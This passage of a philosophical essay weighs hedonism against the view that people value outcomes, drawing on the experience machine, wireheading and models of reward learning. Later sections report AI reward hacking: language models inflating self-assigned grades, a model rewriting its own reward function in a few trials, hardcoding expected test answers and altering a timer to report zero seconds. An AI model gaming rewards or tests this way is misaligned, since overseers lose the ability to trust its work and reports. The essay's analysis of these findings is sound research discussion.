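Hedonists also argue that people have a way of knowing that pleasure is good that they don't have for anything else. In *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette claims that people observe basic moral facts all the time, because when they feel pleasure or pain, they are directly acquainted with its goodness or badness. For example, a man with his hand on a hot stove knows without any theory that the pain is bad.

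*Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* argues from the premise that some ways of forming moral beliefs lead to the truth more often than others. Introspection is a reliable way to learn what an experience is like. Someone can learn through introspection that a sound is loud and, on this argument, that pleasure is good. To conclude that only pleasure is good, a hedonist must add that people's other ways of forming moral beliefs are much less reliable. Singer and de Lazari-Radek do distrust most moral intuitions, because evolution or culture could have produced them whether or not they were true.

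But introspection can only examine experiences. If a friend's loyalty were good in itself, a person could not discover that by examining her feelings, since a loyal friend and a skilful impostor might make her feel the same. So the fact that introspection never finds value outside experience is no evidence that there isn't any. Kraut also doubts that anyone observes goodness even in an experience. He thinks people have a good experience and then judge that it was good, so they can judge other things good in the same way.

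Nor would knowing that pleasure is good stop people from wanting other things as well, as Nozick and Yudkowsky both do.

### One scale for unlike goods

People constantly choose between things that seem to have nothing in common, such as a week at the seaside and a new boiler. This is easy to explain if everything they want is a means to pleasure, because they can ask which option will bring more of it.

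Crisp thinks that pleasure also provides a steadier standard than its rivals. The importance of an achievement depends on what one compares it with. Writing *War and Peace* looks less impressive beside creating the universe, and people might not prize Einstein's physics so highly if everyone were as clever as he was. But on the hedonist theory, a goal is worth suffering for if the person will enjoy achieving it more than she would have enjoyed doing something else.

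Singer and de Lazari-Radek make a related claim about morality, that hedonistic utilitarianism can in principle give a definite answer where W. D. Ross's theory leaves the matter to judgment. Ross held that there are several basic duties, and that when they conflict one can only judge case by case which is the weightiest. Crisp objected that hedonists still have to weigh pleasure against pain. Singer and de Lazari-Radek used to agree with Sidgwick that pain is a negative quantity of pleasure, as a debt is a negative quantity of money. They became less sure after reading Adam Shriver, who argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain arise in different places in the brain and affect motivation differently.

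A more basic problem is that making trade-offs doesn't imply having a single end. The parent in Tomasik's formula trades her own happiness against each of her two children's at a rate of two to one, and none of the three is a means to another. To choose consistently, she needs weights for the things she wants, but those things don't all have to be forms of one underlying good.

Judging lives by pleasure alone can also have awkward implications. In a story of Crisp's, a soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, or the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is mild, like floating drunk in a warm bath, but who can live as long as the soul likes. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Haydn enjoys 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster enjoys 1. Haydn's lifetime total is 7,700 units, which the oyster's total exceeds after 7,700 years.

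Crisp tries to avoid this conclusion. He imagines a woman who has enjoyed both a glass of cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice*, and who says that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing her enjoyment of the novel's wit and syntax. He says that she values the enjoyment in both cases, but that some enjoyments are worth more than any quantity of others. That may be right, and Kraut says something similar about the higher goods of human life. But it gives up much of the advantage claimed for a single end. If no quantity of lemonade equals the novel, the two pleasures can't be compared in common units, and the woman has to judge which kind matters more, much as Ross has to judge which duty does.

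### How pleasure could teach people to refuse the machine

Defenders of hedonism disagree about how much people's refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine needs explaining. *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being* points out that most people would also refuse a very happy and productive life in the real world if they had to leave their family and friends forever, even if it also made others happier. If so, people's reasons for refusing the machine may have little to do with its being a machine. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 8*, quotes Crisp's remark that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish", but suggests that the reluctance may be mere attachment to the status quo. Rawlette, in 80,000 Hours' *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, says that a hedonist should refuse too, except in situations so unlike the usual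 story that getting in would no longer seem strange.

Silverstein rejects his own side's explanations of why people refuse to plug in. He thinks that neither fear of a breakdown nor dread of the moment before plugging in can explain the refusal, and that people refuse because they care about more than their experiences. But he denies that this shows what is good for them. When Nozick says that something "matters" to people, he may mean that they care about it or that it makes their lives go better, and Silverstein accuses him of shifting from the first meaning to the second.

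To show that what people want can differ from what is good for them, Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everybody wants to smoke for its own sake. Smoking gives them no pleasure, yet they neglect everything else for it and refuse a cure when offered one. It is hard to believe that another cigarette would be good for these people, although it is all they want.

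He then explains how people could come to refuse the machine even if only happiness were good for them. He takes the psychology for this explanation from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton.

1. When acting on a desire brings happiness, the desire grows stronger. When it brings unhappiness, the desire grows weaker.
2. People therefore come to want the things that have reliably made them happy, such as friendship and knowledge.
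3. In time they want these things for their own sake. Silverstein took up philosophy because it gave him pleasure, and he now says he would carry on for a while even if the pleasure stopped.
4. Being deceived nearly always ends in suffering, so people come to want contact with reality for its own sake as well.
5. When someone offers them the machine, they act on that desire, although in this one case it leads them away from happiness.

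On this account, when people refuse to enter the machine, it is a sign that their desires are working properly. A desire for contact with reality serves them well in every situation except this choice, which nobody has ever faced. So their refusal cannot show that life in the machine would be worse for them.

Silverstein then argues that if all human desires grew out of happiness, this would be a mysterious coincidence unless happiness were the only thing good for people. But steps 1 to 3 already explain it. If happiness strengthens whatever desires lead to it, people's desires will tend to track happiness whether it is the only good, one good among many or no good at all. Silverstein also allows that happiness may not be the only source of desires, and his example of smokers shows how a desire might grow strong without it.

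### The paradox of hedonism

Sidgwick observed that people who care too much about pleasure tend to miss it, which he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. A tennis player who concentrates on winning will enjoy the match more than one who keeps checking whether she is having fun. Sidgwick thought that scholars have to be curious about their subject, and artists absorbed in their work, to get much pleasure from it. Mill similarly wrote in his *Autobiography* that happy people aim at something other than their own happiness and "find happiness by the way."

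Silverstein combines the paradox with his account of how desires form. Someone who chases happiness directly keeps being disappointed, so the habit of chasing it weakens. Her desires for friendship, knowledge and independence bring her happiness, so they get stronger, until she wants those things more than she wants happiness. To choose the machine, she would have to give up everything else and go straight for happiness, which a lifetime's experience has taught her not to do. Silverstein would expect her to recoil, but he says she would be making a mistake, because the machine is one of the rare cases where going straight for happiness works.

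Crisp compares this with the way many utilitarians think about lying. They follow a rule against it because lies usually do harm, instead of recalculating every time. Similarly, a hedonist might follow a rule of pursuing truth and achievement because that is usually the best way to gain enjoyment.

The comparison works for everyday life, but less well for the machine. A cyclist who avoids a road because it usually floods will take it once she sees it is dry. Similarly, someone who pursues truth only because it usually makes her happier should be willing to make an exception once she is convinced that the machine would make her happier still. She may hesitate out of habit. But if she has thought about it for a month, has no doubts about the machine and still refuses, she is not treating truth as a means to enjoyment.

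The paradox would not spoil her happiness inside either. She would believe she was playing in a real match, and could be as absorbed in it as anyone on a real court.

### Whether a desire that pleasure created is a desire for pleasure

Suppose Silverstein's account of how desires form is correct, and a man took up philosophy thirty years ago for the pleasure of it. A doctor convinces him that he will never enjoy it again, though he could still enjoy gardening. What he does next depends on what he wants now.

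| What he wants now | What he does |
|---|---|
| Philosophy, only as a source of pleasure | Gives it up for gardening as soon as he believes the doctor |
| Philosophy for its own sake, because it used to give him pleasure | Carries on, at least until repeated disappointment wears the desire away |

Silverstein predicts that the man will carry on for a while. He calls such desires intrinsic and quotes Brandt in support: "What we want is an event of a certain sort", such as gaining some knowledge or making one's children better off. Pleasure causes these desires without being their object. In the same way, a woman may love the sea because her grandfather took her sailing, but the object of her love is the sea rather than his company.

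In explaining why people refuse the machine, Silverstein therefore concedes that the outcome view is right about their present motives. If he is right, people who turn the machine down want contact with reality for its own sake, and a feeling rule would predict their choice wrongly. He still defends the separate claim that they would be better off inside.

Learning where a desire came from can prompt someone to re-examine it, but whether she keeps it depends on what else she cares about. A man who realises that he fears all dogs because one bit him when he was four may try to get rid of the fear, but his reason is that it is unpleasant and most dogs are harmless, not simply that it began with a bite. A mother who learned that her love for her son began with the pleasure of holding him would hardly conclude that she should care only about the pleasure. A hedonist could still hope that someone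 who learned that she valued truth only because deception had hurt her would, on reflection, see no further reason to value it, but that too would depend on her other concerns.

### Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro

In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp challenges the thought experiment in another way. He describes Nozick's machine as one that only replays experiences other people have had. He imagines a better machine, where many people share a single virtual world, make choices and form friendships. Someone who climbs Kilimanjaro there has to plan the route, take risks and use as much skill as she would on the real mountain. Crisp says that she really does climb it, in the virtual world.

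If he is right, people can have achievements, friendships and knowledge inside the machine. Someone who refuses to enter it may then be objecting to the loss of the real world. That objection would count against any theory that gives the real world no value in itself, including theories that value friendship and knowledge alongside pleasure. Crisp concludes that the machine has been a distraction. To test whether knowledge matters as well as pleasure, he would compare two people with equal pleasure, only one of whom knows a great deal.

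A commenter on Crisp's post thought he had missed the point that a good life requires some connection with the truth. The commenter accepted that life in a virtual world could be good if the person was able to realise that the world was virtual, and if living there did not damage her ability to tell which of her experiences were accurate. Nozick's machine fails the first condition because it hides the truth from its users.

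Crisp's argument weakens the case for valuing physical reality as such. But it offers little support for the hedonist view about motives, because he says the virtual climb is worthwhile for its planning, skill and risk. A climber might happily enter the shared virtual world but turn down a recording that would feel exactly the same. As the outcome view says, she wants to climb the mountain, even a virtual one, and not just to feel as if she had.

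### Raising everyone's mood

The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, but he does not think wireheading is a good way to do it. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay on his website, says two images put people off lifelong happiness: soma, the drug that keeps the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* docile, and the rat that presses a lever for brain stimulation until it dies of self-neglect. The essay partly attributes people's disgust at these images to evolution, which tied feelings to beliefs about the world.

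Pearce proposes instead to change people's genes so that they feel well all the time, but better at some times than others. For example, someone whose mood now ranges from −5 to 5 on an invented scale might then range from 5 to 15. A friend's visit would still feel better than an empty afternoon, so she would still have a reason to invite her friend. She could go on working, learning and looking after other people.

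The woman in the example has lost none of her contact with the world, so the objection from some critics that this is just Nozick's machine is weak. Pearce discusses that objection in a passage reprinted in *The Meaning Machine*. Because she keeps that contact, her accepting the offer would reveal little about what she values. If her friends, her work and everything else she cares about are as they were before, she should accept under the feeling rule and has no reason to refuse under the outcome rule.

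Pearce's preferences among kinds of happiness are more revealing. He looks forward to states of mind that are "sublime, cerebral and empathetic" and calls the alternatives squalid. He also quotes the Dalai Lama, who said in 2005 that he would be the first patient for a safe electrode that removed negative emotions "without impairing intelligence and the critical mind". Hedonists have good reasons to keep their intelligence, since people need it to stay alive and look after each other. But suppose machines did all of that for them, and a dull, solitary bliss felt exactly as good as the sublime kind and lasted as long. Under the feeling rule, the two would be equally good, and anyone who still preferred to keep their intelligence and their friends would want something more than pleasure.

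## The case that people value both, and how learning from reward could produce that

People can want things other than pleasure and still want pleasure. A woman may spend Saturday with an aunt who will have forgotten the visit by evening, and spend Sunday at the beach. The simplest explanation is that she wants her aunt to have company and also wants to enjoy herself. A hedonist has to find some pleasure or relief that explains the visit, and someone who thought that feelings never mattered to people for their own sake would have to find a further purpose for the beach trip.

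For Yudkowsky in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, full value requires both a genuine discovery and someone's joy in it, whereas Tomasik's parent simply adds up separate goods. One formula covers both ways of combining them:

value = *a* × joy + *b* × discovery + *c* × joy × discovery

Here *a* is the weight on joy alone, *b* the weight on discovery alone, and *c* the weight on having both. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 1, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, and that a genuine discovery counts as 1 and a fake one as 0. A genuine discovery that brings 4 units of joy is worth 4 + 5 + 4 = 13, so a pill would have to supply more than 13 units of joy to beat it. If *a* is 0, no pill can beat it, however strong. Someone who refuses every pill might therefore still care a great deal about joy, but only when it comes from something real.

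In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, published on the website for their 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that humans steer towards enjoyment they expect to feel as well as towards states of the world. They regard this as a peculiarity of human minds, and point out that the chess program Stockfish beats the best players without looking forward to winning. An AI that wanted only titanium cubes would turn down an offer of happiness, because a happy version of itself would make fewer cubes.

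In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, which is wanting more reward and caring about nothing else. He suspects that felt pleasure and the brain's reward signal are related in a complicated way. If they were the same, he says, almost everyone would have the weak drive and almost nobody would have the strong one.

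### A planner whose desires keep changing

Byrnes attributes the weak drive to the way people learn. He thinks the brain uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings, learns to predict how much reward different situations bring, and uses both to plan. The agent has to experience a situation to find out its actual reward. For example, someone might expect a film to bore her the second time, then enjoy it even more.

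Byrnes divides such an agent into a planner, which chooses the available plan it finds most desirable, and a simple process he calls a "demon", which edits the planner's desires. If the planner gives an event 10 points of desirability and the event brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the planner had in mind at the time. The demon doesn't understand what those ideas mean or where reward comes from, so it can easily change the desirability of the wrong ones.

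According to Byrnes, the human cortex learns most of the model during a person's lifetime, while the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other regions help generate rewards and correct desires. The whole system tends to collect more reward as it learns. But the planner makes the choices, and it may desire food, friendship or not stubbing a toe. It will pursue reward itself only if the editing process has made the idea of reward desirable.

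Byrnes gives three considerations that affect whether this happens. First, if credit for a surprising reward goes mainly to ideas that came just before it, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much. Second, once an idea predicts a reward accurately, the reward is no longer a surprise, so it doesn't make a second idea desirable. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". Third, there may be a built-in bias towards crediting simple sensory features over abstract knowledge, though Byrnes says he is still confused about how that works.

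The possible bias partly supports the outcome view and partly weakens it. "A signal in my brain" is an abstract idea, so the bias would make people less likely to want the signal. But a sweet taste is much simpler than the fact that a distant friend is well. If the bias is strong, people may come to want many sensations for their own sake and few distant outcomes.

### Candy and the signal in the brain

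Byrnes's example of finders keepers is candy, which children learn to want long before they hear that it causes certain signals in the brain. A simple rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed for animal learning in 1972, shows what happens:

change in value = learning rate × (reward − total predicted reward)

The expression in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward someone receives and the reward she predicted. Her predicted reward is the sum of the values of all the ideas she has in mind. The learning rate sets how much she changes those values after each surprise. The numbers below are illustrative and assume a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward of 10 for each piece of candy.

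A girl eats her first piece of candy with no expectations, so the value of "candy" rises by 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2. The second piece raises it by 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6, to 3.6. After twenty pieces it is about 9.9, and it eventually settles at 10.

Years later, a biology teacher tells her about the signal. She now eats candy with both ideas in mind, but "candy" already predicts the whole reward, so the value of "signal in my brain" changes by 0.2 × (10 − 10) = 0. She understands the signal but has no desire for it. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

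Suppose a second child somehow knows about the signal before her first piece of candy. Both ideas start at 0 and gain 2 from that piece. At the second piece, their combined prediction is 4, so each gains 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2. They eventually settle at 5 each. This child wants both candy and the signal, and would want either one equally if it came without the other.

Finally, an experimenter stimulates the first girl's brain directly, producing a reward of 30 without any candy. She has only the signal in mind, which starts with a value of 0, so its value rises by 0.2 × (30 − 0) = 6. A second session adds 0.2 × (30 − 6) = 4.8. She now values the signal at 10.8 and candy at 10.

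| Situation | Ideas in mind | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Change in each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First girl's first candy | Candy | 0 | 10 | +2 |
| First girl's candy after the biology lesson | Candy and signal | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second child's first candy | Candy and signal | 0 | 10 | +2 |
| First girl's first stimulation | Signal | 0 | 30 | +6 |

Blocking protects the girl only until she tries the wire. With no candy present, she was not expecting a reward, so even stimulation no more rewarding than candy would have taught her to want it, though more slowly. The learning rule has no term for pleasure, so she could come to crave stimulation she hardly enjoyed.

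Few toddlers know about brain signals, but a toddler can notice that eating candy feels nice. The feeling could therefore share credit for the reward with the candy from the start, as the brain signal does for the second child. If so, people would grow up wanting both candy and good feelings, without particularly caring about the accompanying brain signal, which is roughly the mixed view. The feeling's share of the credit would depend on timing, since a person usually sees and smells candy before enjoying it.

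### Objecting to a change of desires in advance

People also have desires about their own desires. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that changed, but he would care very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A planner that understands how its desires change can try to prevent the changes it dislikes. The girl could refuse the wire for the same reason Yudkowsky refuses the discovery pill, since two sessions would leave her wanting stimulation more than candy.

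The editing process does not guarantee consistent desires either. In Byrnes's model, the same plan can seem desirable or undesirable depending on how a person thinks about it. She might love the idea of lifelong bliss and hate the idea of floating in a tank, although Nozick's machine involves both. Her weights in the mixed formula would then depend partly on which description she had in mind.

### Would a cleverer learner want the signal itself?

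On Byrnes's model, a person can know all about the reward signal without wanting it. The opposing argument is that a capable enough learner will notice that the signal is what pays, and go for it directly. Africa and Ting prove a simple version. They assume that rewards run from 0 to 1, that one action always sets the reward to 1, and that honest work brings at most *r*, which is less than 1. Each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. An agent that always manipulates its reward then collects

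1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

An agent that manipulates its reward to get 1 at every step receives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. If honest work brings a reward *r* of 0.6, an agent that works honestly for one step and manipulates its reward from then on gets 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. For any discount factor, the honest step lowers the agent's total by at least 1 − *r* compared with manipulating from the start.

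The proof identifies the best way to collect reward, but does not show that a learner will discover it or want to follow it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not what trained agents primarily try to get. He defends and partly revises the argument in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. A man eating pizza with friends has probably been thinking about the friends, the way to the shop and the slice in front of him, so those thoughts gain strength. Thoughts about reward gain strength only if he was having them too.

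There are also proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that maximises reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume the algorithm takes every option into account. If people learned like that, a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually draw them there. Real learners leave most options untried. Many people, for example, never try cocaine.

Turner's claim is about an agent's main motive, and he accepts that most people also care somewhat about how things feel. He expects that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

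Turner was writing mainly about algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, and critics object that people make their important decisions by planning. A planner who ranks options by predicted reward, and predicts accurately, should rank a wire first once she learns that it would bring an enormous reward. Byrnes can answer that learning a fact does not by itself create a desire. The girl in the candy example could correctly write down "this wire would give me a reward of 30" and still give the wire a value of 0, because only a surprising reward can change that value. The disagreement is therefore about whether factual knowledge of reward affects desire. In people it sometimes seems to, as when a friend's praise makes someone want to try a restaurant, but the friend is usually praising the food, and someone who already wants good food needs no new desire to act on the advice.

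### A red button and a wire behind the wall

Readers of Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* had the same disagreement in 2025. Byrnes was responding to an essay by the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who predicted that future agents would learn mostly from their own experience. He agreed that powerful AI might well work this way but argued that no one knew how to make it care about human welfare.

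In the discussion, Byrnes described an agent that gets a reward whenever somebody presses a red button on the wall. He expected the agent to want the button pressed and to seize control of the button if it could. But he did not expect it to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it understood buttons well enough to use them in its own projects.

One reader found this "awfully delicate", arguing that a very stupid agent would be happy watching videos of the button, a cleverer one would care about the real button, and one slightly cleverer still would realise that the wire led to its own reward circuit. Byrnes replied that videos bring no reward, so the agent would soon learn that they were not the real thing. Shorting the wire would bring a reward, and an agent that tried it would want to do it again. But an agent that had not tried it would judge the plan by its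 existing values, and by those values shorting the wire would destroy the best thing in the world and brainwash the agent into no longer caring about it.

Neither Byrnes nor the reader wanted to take cocaine. The reader concluded from this that learning from reward during a lifetime cannot fully explain human values, and that evolution must have supplied people's attachment to reality. Byrnes concluded instead that learning from reward does not make people want cocaine. He added that evolution works partly through reward, as when an inborn fear of heights teaches a child to keep away from cliffs.

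Their shared refusal is weak evidence because cocaine and Jennison's droud are bad choices even for someone who wants only good feelings. One reader of Turner's essay makes a similar point about reward and suspects many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably.

A better example from the same discussion has two buttons. One makes a rabbit vanish painlessly, the other makes it vanish painfully, and both come with a pill that erases the memory. A woman choosing between them will feel the same afterwards whichever she presses. On Byrnes's account she can still choose, because the idea of hurting a rabbit seems bad to her while she is deciding. She could also press either button and have a pleasant thought by thinking about a holiday, which counts against the reply a hedonist might give, that she picks whichever idea is more pleasant to think about.

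### What AI systems trained on reward have done

Researchers rarely know what rewards shaped a person, but they can record every reward they give an AI system. They can therefore check directly whether training on reward produces a system that pursues the reward signal.

Africa and Ting, whose proof appears above, also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

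| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of quality |
| Honest | Yes | An outside measure of quality |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the models graded their summaries about 0.92 above their actual scores when the grade was the reward, and about 0.55 above when the grade had no effect on the reward. So more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and about 0.37 came from using the grade as the reward. Inflation was smaller on film reviews, where right and wrong answers were clear, at about 0.20 when the grade was the reward.

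Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with their design, since a right answer earned no reward in that condition. Mistral may just have kept an ability it already had.

The experiment shows that reward can train a model to give itself high grades, but not that the models wanted reward. Turner's account also predicts high grades, because rewarding a model for giving a high grade makes it more likely to give one again. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to test whether a model looks for new ways to raise its reward when the old one stops working.

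Turner thinks people often confuse pursuing the reward number for its own sake with other kinds of cheating. He says AI models caught cheating by 2025 had almost always found a solution their designers did not intend, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program that was supposed to calculate them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cut corners more than any other he had used. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Turner says it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

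That is strong evidence that the model had no general tendency to tamper. It is weaker evidence about a model that tampered often during training, because that model would learn how much reward tampering brings, just as the girl in the candy example was indifferent to the wire only until she tried it.

Readers of Turner's essay disagreed about more recent models. One thought that o3, an OpenAI model, does want to "solve the task" in some sense. It sometimes does strange things that nobody rewarded in training, as long as they fit its idea of a solution, but this reader doubted that it would short-circuit its own reward. Another mentioned a model that had to speed up a program and instead changed the timer to report zero seconds. Whether that counts as pursuing the reward signal depends on whether the timer is part of the reward system or part of the world it measures. Byrnes thinks a timer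 is more like a camera, which supplies information to the reward system from outside.

Cheating does not have to come from rewards for cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* criticises a paper that explained such behaviour with examples of badly chosen rewards, then demonstrated it with language models that cheat at chess. The paper did not examine how those models had been trained. The essay speculates that training a model to be eager to please, in conversations where cheating is impossible, could make it cheat more elsewhere.

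Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model could come to pursue reward itself. He had assumed that agents would form other goals before they had any concept of reward, as people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models read about reward before anyone trains them with rewards. Like the second child in the candy example, they already have both ideas when that training begins, so both can get credit for the reward.

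He still predicts that ordinary reward training will not produce a system that mainly pursues reward, and he has said what would prove him wrong. Given a choice between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting the reward, the system would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal. This is the same test that Soares's experimenter gives the stamp-collecting robot.

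If Turner is right about AI systems, other learners trained on reward would also pass up the reward signal, so people's dislike of wireheading would not count against the theory that they get their values by learning from reward. But the comparison with people is limited, because a language model learns from human writing, including writing about wireheads, and this may partly explain how it responds to reward. These experiments also measure the pursuit of a number, whereas a person who wireheads is pursuing a feeling.

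### Reward as evidence of what a person values

John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that people use reward to find out what they value, whereas in the accounts so far, reward creates desires. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I tried it and it bored me" seems to be reporting a mistake about her own values. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that her brain treats the disappointing reward as evidence about her values and revises its beliefs about them as it would any other belief.

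Wentworth and Lorell compare this with watching an invented object, a "squirgle", in a computer-generated video. No squirgle exists, but a viewer can still recognise it from one moment to the next, discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there later. The squirgle counts as a thing because "one object seen from many angles" is a much shorter description of the images than a list of coloured dots. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that her rewards have a short description as the products of one consistent set of values. They accept that human rewards might not fit any such description, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

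This makes it possible to tell a change in values from a discovery about them. A new parent's rewards may follow a different pattern after the birth than before, which is a change in values. A man who has always thought he wanted power may feel surprisingly squeamish when he has to harm someone to get it. If he would have felt the same at any earlier time, he has discovered something about what he valued all along.

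It also helps them explain why people might distrust a wire. If half of the television screen turns solid blue, the viewer assumes the television has broken, not that half of the squirgle has become a blue square, because televisions often break like that. Similarly, someone who feels a rush from a drug can conclude that the drug is interfering with her rewards, without changing her beliefs about her values.

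The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, reaches a similar position by asking what reward could be in humans. If it consists of inborn signals from things like food, sex and injury, then science and love are only means to those signals, and the best possible life is spent pressing a button that triggers them. If reward instead consists of achieving the goals people have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish, then it cannot explain how people acquired those goals.

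De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate the inborn signals that teach the mind from the quantity the mind tries to obtain, which he calls basic value. He compares the signals to the light that reaches the eye. A person uses that light to judge how far away a tree is, but her judgment is about the tree, not her retina. She can also revise her judgments by reasoning. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, although she has received no new reward.

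On this account, reward from a wire is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and people can discount it once they know where it comes from. De Font-Reaulx also notes that the standard learning rules still work if the signals are right on average. They fail if the signals are consistently wrong in one direction. For example, someone whose basic value depends on healthy eating, but whose signals respond to sugar, will never learn the right diet from the signals alone.

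The account explains why people might not want the reward signal, but it does not rule out hedonism. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role, as the quantity that regulates motivation. In his example, Kurt tries to maximise holiness, and his behaviour makes sense even if nothing is holy. For a hedonist, the quantity could be pleasure. A wire that produced the signal without the pleasure would then mislead her, but one that produced real pleasure would give her what she wanted.

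De Font-Reaulx also thinks that nothing has intrinsic or instrumental value outright, because every motive aims at expected basic value. If he is right, the way all three views divide up motives is in doubt, and whether she wants her aunt to have company for its own sake is not quite the right question. But a woman whose estimate of basic value depends on her aunt having company would still turn down a false memory of the visit, while a woman whose estimate depends on her own contentment would accept it.

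### Whether there is any fact to find

Byrnes objects to the way Wentworth and Lorell explain people's reactions to drugs. Some people who feel a drug rush say the drug is awesome and they want more, while others say it is interfering with their rewards. He thinks the difference is whether the idea of themselves taking the drug appeals to them, and that people who call the reward unreliable are mostly expressing that the idea doesn't appeal to them. In his example, an allergy pill makes a man more and more tired. At first the man may treat the tiredness as an outside intrusion. Later he says he's tired and is going to bed instead of working. The pill acts on him in the same way throughout, but at some point he starts to treat its effects as his own wishes.

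If Byrnes is right, two people could receive the same rewards and still disagree about what they value. One might regard the bliss from a wire as a fault in the reward signal, and the other as the best thing that signal has ever registered. Choosing the shortest description may not settle the matter, because "one set of values plus a fault" and "a new set of values" could be about equally short.

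Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, takes the doubt further in "The Blue-Minimizing Robot" (2011). His robot scans its surroundings with a camera as it moves and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. An onlooker would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue things. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram into the room, the robot fires at the hologram for ever and ignores the projector. When someone fits a colour-reversing lens over its camera, it fires at yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens.

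The robot doesn't behave as if it wants an outcome, since it leaves the projector alone. It doesn't behave as if it wants a signal either, since it could see less blue by pointing its camera at a grey wall but doesn't. It follows its program, and "minimising blue" is an observer's summary of what the program does in ordinary surroundings. If people are like this, then "they want outcomes" and "they want feelings" are also summaries of ordinary behaviour, and asking which is true of wireheading applies them to a situation that neither was meant to describe.

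Unlike the robot, people can change what they do because of what they learn. Alexander imagines giving the robot human intelligence and explaining holograms to it. It keeps firing, because its intelligence isn't connected to its laser. A man shooting at what he thinks is a wolf will usually stop when he learns that it's a hologram. A person who pursues the same end but changes her methods whenever she learns they are failing has a goal in a sense that the robot does not.

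Probably only some human values pass that test. Suppose a widow leaves her house to her niece and turns down a drug that would give her a false memory of signing the will. If she still turns it down when the doctor describes it more attractively, she wants her niece to have the house. A man who says yes to "lifelong bliss" on Monday and no to "a tank with electrodes" on Tuesday may have no settled preference, at least until he has considered both descriptions together and made up his mind.

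## What people say when offered a machine of perfect experiences

Nozick predicted that most people would refuse the experience machine, and for decades many philosophers accepted his prediction. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) lists 28 authors who treat the machine as a decisive argument against hedonism or related theories. When Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 version to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71% of their participants refused the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

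Philosophers give much the same answer. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions, including "Experience machine (would you enter?)". According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 who answered that question said no or leaned that way, 13% said yes or leaned that way, and 10% gave some other answer. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers wonder whether they should have asked if entering is rational. A philosopher might believe she would be better off inside and still say no because she knows she would be too afraid to enter.

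Refusal was less common in a later survey. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) reports that 58% of 140 American online workers turned the machine down. Weijers asked them to imagine that they had already tried it and found life in it far more enjoyable and varied, with none of the usual health problems. They were to assume that it always worked and to ignore the effect on other people.

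The PhilPapers question is about what someone would do, whereas Weijers asked his online workers for "the best thing for you to do for yourself", which is about what benefits them. The workers' answers therefore bear more directly on value hedonism than on what motivates people.

### People who hear that they are already inside

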